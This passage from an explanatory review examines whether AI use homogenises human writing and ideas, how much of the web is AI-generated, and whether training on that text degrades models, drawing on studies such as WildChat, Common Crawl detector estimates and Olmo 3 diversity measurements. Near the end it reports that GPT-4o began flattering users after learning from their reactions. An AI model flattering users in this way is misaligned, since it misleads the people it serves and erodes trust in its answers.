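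| 2021 to 2025 | 0.42% to 0.45% |
| 2026 | 0.39% |

The rise in formulaic writing in papers began in 2021, three conferences before any author could have used ChatGPT, and disappeared in 2026, when AI use was probably at its highest. Comparing only 2020 with 2025 could therefore mislead a researcher into attributing the rise to ChatGPT. Growing interest in AI as a subject doesn't explain it either, because the rise remained after phrases with AI vocabulary were removed. Standard text can also distort the measure, because the most widely shared phrases in 2020 came from a copyright notice.

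### AI tools and the choice of research topics

Researchers can also converge on the same questions. In their 2026 Nature paper, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million research papers relied on AI. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists.

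This resembles the diversity paradox in recommender systems, in which individuals gain while the group loses variety. However, this is limited evidence about chatbots. The papers date from 1980 to 2025, and "AI" includes machine learning as well as generative tools, according to Scimex's *AI tools help scientists' careers advance at the expense of scientific exploration*. A biologist who trained a neural network to classify cells in 2015 would therefore count as an AI user.

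The narrowing was also found by comparing papers that used AI with papers that did not, so it doesn't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than before. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI encourages scientists to converge on the same solutions to known problems. But machine learning works best where data are plentiful, and scientists in those fields may use AI because of the topics they already study. Following the same scientists before and after they adopt AI would test more directly whether AI causes the narrowing.

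### Ideas in 837,989 chat conversations

These studies all concern AI's influence on people. Qiu and colleagues, whose lock-in theorem describes how mutual trust between people and an AI can entrench a false belief, also looked for signs of the full loop in real use. They analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through one website over a year. They expected users' ideas to become less varied when OpenAI replaced a model with a version trained on newer human data.

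The researchers had an LLM extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broad ones near the trunk. They concentrated on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. For each pair of concepts in users' messages, they found the smallest branch that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number on that branch, diversity is

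1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

It is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it is 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of a thousand concepts.

This measure is very sensitive to repetition. If one pair in a thousand is identical and the other 999 are completely unrelated, the average of T/B is about 1,000, and diversity is again 0.5. A few users who repeatedly send similar requests could therefore change the result greatly. The researchers reduced this problem by removing 97,809 conversations that began with the same text as many others, but reworded repetitions would remain.

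### What changed when new versions arrived

Over the whole year, the value-laden concepts in messages to GPT-4 became less varied, while those in messages to GPT-3.5 became more varied. If chatbots simply narrowed people's ideas, variety should have fallen in both. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have divided their tasks between the two models, but say that this doesn't fully explain the difference.

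Their main evidence comes from a regression-kink design, which looks for a sudden change in the slope of a trend. Suppose diversity falls by 0.01 a month before an update and by 0.03 a month afterwards. The kink is the difference, −0.02 a month. Gradual influences, such as users' growing experience with chatbots, should change the slope slowly, not suddenly on the day of an update.

The researchers had enough data to test three updates, one to GPT-4 and two to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three. The results for the last GPT-3.5 update were less consistent, because only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant downturn and one pointed upwards.

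A kink could also appear because different people began using the site. To check this, the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users and adjusted for time, language and other factors. Diversity again fell after updates, but on the main measure, a result at least this strong would occur about 7 per cent of the time even if updates had no effect (p = 0.07). Diversity fell on all six measures, and two of the declines were statistically significant.

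The kink could have other explanations. A new version may refuse more political questions or give longer answers, which would change what users type next even if the model had learned nothing from them. The update would then have caused the kink without a feedback loop. Events such as the end of a school term can also change people's questions within days. With only three updates, one or two such coincidences would affect the result.

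The study doesn't establish the link from users' data to the new models either. WildChat's conversations may not have entered OpenAI's training data, and Qiu and colleagues assume these conversations resemble those that did. They call their evidence early-stage and say they do not yet know why diversity dropped. They suggest randomised trials. Chatbot companies could run these on their own users, and outsiders could run them with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

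### Do shared words mean shared thoughts?

Morteza Dehghani, senior author of the paper by Sourati and colleagues, thinks less varied language could narrow how people reason. He argues in *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?* (University of Southern California, 2026) that language shapes people's inner reasoning as well as expressing it.

The rewriting experiment cannot test this idea, because the writers had finished their texts before a model changed them. The models also left the content largely intact. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, 87 per cent of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original. People can likewise change their words without changing their ideas, as when someone starts to say "mug" instead of "cup".

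Rewriting removed some clues about the writers. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict traits such as political affiliation from people's original writing, then applied them to the rewritten versions. The accuracy score for political affiliation, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.66 to 0.59, compared with 0.49 for guessing. The programs also labelled more Republicans as Democrats. But they were trained only on the original texts, so they may have missed clues that survived in another form. Training new programs on the rewritten texts would show how much information was lost.

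Shared words are therefore weak evidence of shared thought, and two critics can also make the same objection to a film in entirely different words. The WildChat analysis comes closer to measuring ideas, but it measures which subjects people raise rather than their opinions on them. If one user argues for the death penalty and another against it, their messages may contain the same concepts and count as similar. The experiments on assisted writing are stronger evidence that AI changes what people think, since participants took on an assistant's plots and opinions, but the experiments lasted only one session.

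Researchers can study decisions directly in the board game Go because players have recorded their moves for decades. Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. After programs began to beat the best humans in 2016, players made better decisions and more often played moves that nobody had tried. The programs had shown that some long-held beliefs about good play were wrong, which gave players new ideas to explore.

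This is evidence against the view that learning from AI always makes people less inventive. It does not rule out conformity, because the researchers compared each move with earlier games. Players could differ from their predecessors while all learning the same new openings from the same programs. Go also rewards originality more than most writing does, because surprising an opponent may win the game.

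## Whether deployed models have degraded

Chatbots have changed the text that people publish, and developers train new models on that text. To show that model collapse has happened outside the laboratory, researchers would have to find a newer product that does worse than an older one and trace the decline to AI text in its training data. Xie and Hu list regression, text generation and image synthesis as areas where researchers have observed collapse, but the studies they cite for these are theoretical or experimental.

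### How much of the web is AI text

The most thorough estimate of how much web content is AI-generated comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web and a major source of training data, across 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that AI had written or edited about 24 per cent of pages in the last snapshot. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

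Other studies used different samples. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), produced for the Pew Research Center, covers 490,000 English pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses pages sampled soon after they first appeared in the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, counts only articles.

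| Source | What was counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, old and new | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, old and new | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, old and new | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
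| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | First half of 2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New articles | Since early 2025 | About 50% |

Much of the variation comes from old pages, which AI could not have written. Pew Research Center's figures of 35 per cent for new pages and about 10 per cent for all pages are consistent if about 30 per cent of pages are new. But according to its methodology, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, and those pages may not be typical.

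Definitions of AI content also differ. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many writers use AI for an outline or a rewrite. Graphite counts an article only if most of its text appears to be AI-written or AI-assisted, while Visokay and colleagues also count pages that AI has edited.

### How reliable the detectors are

A detector misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text, so researchers have to correct its raw count. If p is the true share of AI pages, the share it flags is

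(share of AI pages it catches) × p + (share of human pages it flags) × (1 − p)

Visokay and colleagues relied mainly on an open detector from Pangram. In tests, it flagged about 72.5 per cent of fully AI-written English text. It also flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022, when the web contained hardly any AI text. If a detector with these rates flags 27 per cent of pages, the true share of AI-written pages is (0.27 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045), or 33 per cent. The researchers used a more elaborate version of this calculation, with separate error rates for different kinds of page.

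They also checked whether the early flags were mistakes. A newer commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open detector had flagged.

The estimates for other languages are much less reliable. The open detector caught only 36 per cent of the AI text in the one non-English test collection, and that text came from models of about 2023. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages that no test collection covers. A second detector, Binoculars, was meant to check English pages independently, but the researchers estimate that it did hardly better than chance on web pages. The overall figure therefore depends almost entirely on one detector, and the stated margin of error, less than one percentage point either way, is probably too narrow.

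Pew used the same open detector as Visokay and colleagues but found AI text on about 10 per cent of English pages, compared with their 33 per cent. Pew set a stricter threshold, at which the detector flagged only about 1 per cent of early pages, but missed pages alone are unlikely to explain the gap. Pew's detector would have to miss about 70 per cent of AI pages, and a commercial version gave similar totals. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and Pew describes no such minimum. These short pages and the pages that could not be read made up 42 per cent of the archive. If Pew had kept them all and its detector had flagged none, the comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues would be 19 per cent, still well above Pew's. Until someone reconciles the two studies, a tenth to a third is a fair range for the share of English pages with AI text.

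None of this covers most social media, because Common Crawl cannot reach pages behind a login and many platforms block it.

### How much reaches the training data

Training data can contain a smaller share of AI text than the web does, because developers select what they use. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI wrote or edited 11.6 per cent of pages on the web's best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5 per cent on the least connected. Their estimate is about 6 per cent for US government and university domains and 29.5 per cent for .com domains.

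Filtering training data for quality doesn't keep out all AI text. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran a detector on FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, two public, quality-filtered training collections. The estimated probability of AI text was flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply. The use of phrases such as "rich tapestry" followed the same pattern.

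Developers respond with data cleaning, watermarks, rules for synthetic data or what Racca, Valko and Sanyal call "blissful ignorance" in *Language Generation with Replay* (2026). Cleaning has limits. Deleting every page that the open Pangram detector flags would cut the AI share from 33 to about 12 per cent among English-only pages, but only from 17 to about 11 or 12 per cent in other languages. The detector also flagged 28.5 per cent of the early, human-written text on pages that mix English with another language, so deleting everything it flags could reduce the variety that cleaning is supposed to protect.

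How much harm the remaining AI text does depends partly on how varied it is. Dolezal and colleagues scored how similar pages were in meaning, with 1 being identical. Pairs of AI pages averaged 0.070 and pairs of other pages averaged 0.053, so AI pages were about a third more alike but still very different from one another. Pages were also more similar overall in months with more AI text, though anything else that changed steadily over those 33 months could produce the same correlation. They found no significant increase in false claims or in similarity of style.

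### Synthetic data that developers choose

Developers also deliberately use AI to produce training data. Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers published the data and a copy of the model from each stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes these stages. The developers trained the base model on 6 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned the "Think" version on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Next they trained it on about 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempted about 105,000 tasks and received rewards for answers that passed an automatic check.

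This differs from the replace regime in experiments on model collapse. Olmo's synthetic solutions came from other models, and they followed the base training instead of replacing it. Even if each solution were 10,000 tokens long, they would total only 0.4 per cent of the base training text.

Checking answers also adds information that the model did not have. A model that solves a hard problem in 30 per cent of attempts has a 99.7 per cent chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. Training on the correct answers can make the next version more reliable.

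The same check can reduce variety. Suppose the model uses a common method in 90 per cent of attempts and a rare one in the other 10 per cent. The common method works 80 per cent of the time and the rare one 40 per cent, so the rare method supplies only about 5 per cent of the correct answers. If the developer trains on all the correct answers, accuracy rises but the rare method becomes rarer.

### What rising test scores show

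If AI text on the web had caused a general decline, newer models should do worse on difficult tests. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share of the web roughly doubled between January 2025 and August 2026.

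A rise this large is strong evidence against a general decline in capability. But AI text could still do some damage that better training methods and more computing power outweigh. To measure any damage, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the AI text and one without.

Scores like these are also a poor measure of what model collapse affects first, which is the variety of a model's output and its knowledge of rare things. On a puzzle with one correct answer, a model can get full marks by solving it the same way every time. ARC-AGI-2 tests reasoning about patterns, so a model could lose information about an obscure historical figure or get worse at a language with few speakers without its score falling. Even on a test of general knowledge, losing a few rare facts would barely change the average score.

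### Variety from one model to the next

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured variety across model generations directly. They asked 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, about 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, with 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. They then split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. If pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, diversity is

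exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally common claims give a diversity of 4. If one claim makes up 70 per cent of the total and the other three 10 per cent each, diversity is about 2.6.

Diversity generally rose from one version to the next in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, but not in Qwen, a Chinese family. GPT-5 had the highest average diversity score, 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for each topic scored about 19 per cent higher, at 3,110. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, so increasing size alone does not explain the rise.

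These results are evidence against the idea that each new model makes a narrower range of claims than the last. They do not show what happens to rare knowledge, because Wright and colleagues chose only topics with a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, before much of the recent growth in AI text.

For topics specific to one country, the researchers compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The answers reflected the English version significantly more for five of eight countries, and the local version significantly more for none. The prompts were in English, which may have contributed to this gap. Because the researchers pooled all the models, the comparison doesn't show whether the gap is growing.

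### Which stage of training narrows the output

Karouzos and colleagues traced where Olmo 3 loses variety. They had each version answer every prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, across 15 kinds of task. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Stage | Think version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62 | −38 |
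| Training on preferred answers | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Imitating other models' answers removed more variety than training on preferences did. A GPT model supplied some of the preferences, so even the second row does not isolate the effect of human preferences. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept an average of 93 per cent of the base model's diversity.

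Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38 per cent of the loss remained in a test of short Python programs and 83 per cent remained in a test of following instructions. In creative writing, where no answer is wrong, diversity fell by 63 per cent, although an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

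Training on a broader set of examples restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity in Olmo 3's Instruct version, which started from the Think version's first stage. The narrowing was partly reversible, perhaps because a few rounds of fine-tuning leave much of the base model's knowledge in place. Xie and Hu write that researchers generally consider model collapse, by contrast, to be irreversible.

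All these losses occur after the model has learned from the web, so a chatbot could sound repetitive even if its web data were varied. The comparison can't show whether AI text on the web also narrows models. If such text had narrowed Olmo's base model, the researchers would still have counted that model's diversity as 100 per cent. Testing this would require base models trained in the same way on web text from different years.

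### Deployed systems that learn from their own effects

AI text can also affect a chatbot without new training, because many chatbots look up web pages before they answer. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that a model's responses collapse when it retrieves documents it wrote. This loop could act faster than model collapse, since a page can influence answers as soon as a search engine lists it. At present, retrieval seems to help, since it made answers considerably more diverse in Wright and colleagues' tests, but they warn that this benefit could disappear if AI text fills the sources.

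GPT-4o is a documented case of a deployed model that got worse partly because of feedback, as it began flattering users after learning from their reactions. A gradual loss of variety in a recommender would be harder to spot. If a music service stops suggesting a singer, it collects few new plays of their songs, so its next model has little data that would lead it to recommend them. The company could still accurately predict how people react to the songs it suggests. It would discover the mistake only if it sometimes recommended songs at random, or if listeners found the singer some other way.

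### Human data that AI has already shaped

Developers can keep archives from before 2022, filter out AI text and pay people to write new material. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue that these measures can keep AI text out of the training data but cannot restore the behaviour of people whom AI has already influenced.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to accept a job, follows its advice without checking it, and later writes a blog post about the decision. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would let the post through, because a person wrote every word. But the next model trained on it would still learn from a choice that came largely from the chatbot. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call this "AI delegation", meaning reliance on AI for an important decision with little independent checking or thought. They fear that it could make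 people's choices more alike, weaken their ability to decide for themselves and spread the values built into a few models.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that nobody has shown that delegation is widespread. Most of the studies they cite surveyed people about whether they use or would use AI, and did not observe their decisions. They also compare the loop to the printing press, which influenced what people thought and therefore what was worth printing. Human writing has never been independent of earlier media, so a loss of independence need not harm later models. For example, if a chatbot corrects a common mistake, later human data improves.

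The loop builds up only if AI changes what people want, rather than just what they do while they use it. Suppose 20 per cent of people would choose an option on their own, and a chatbot recommends it to everyone who asks. If 30 per cent of people ask the chatbot and a quarter of those follow it regardless of their own preference, the option's share rises to 26 per cent. It stays there as long as people's own preferences remain the same. But if each generation comes to prefer what the previous one chose, the share reaches about 32 per cent in the next round and keeps growing.

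Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno propose ways to test their ideas. They predict, for example, that repeated exposure to confident AI advice will make people do less of their own searching, and that choices will converge most where a few similar models dominate and people have little access to other experts. Such studies would show how AI affects people, but not whether those effects matter for later models.

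To find out whether chatbots degrade later models by changing how people write, researchers would have to train models on the affected writing. They could randomly give some people access to a chatbot for several months, then ask everyone to write without it and train one model on each group's texts. If the model trained on the chatbot users' writing produced less varied text or knew fewer rare facts, filtering out AI text would not be enough to prevent degradation. If the two models were equally good, the influence on people might be real but unimportant for training.

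A comparison of text from before and after 2022 would be cheaper but harder to interpret. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model on each year's web text and found that each model best predicted text from nearby years. Web pages had been growing longer and their topics shifting since at least 2013. To attribute a difference to chatbots, researchers would have to show that human writing changed faster after 2022 than before, and changed most among the people who used chatbots most.

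They would also need to know which texts people wrote themselves. If people pick up phrases that AI uses often, detectors may begin to misclassify their writing as AI text. Visokay and colleagues allow for one shift in error rates after 2021, but a gradual change in how people write could still distort their estimates. A developer who filtered out AI text with a detector that made this mistake would lose some human writing published since chatbots spread.
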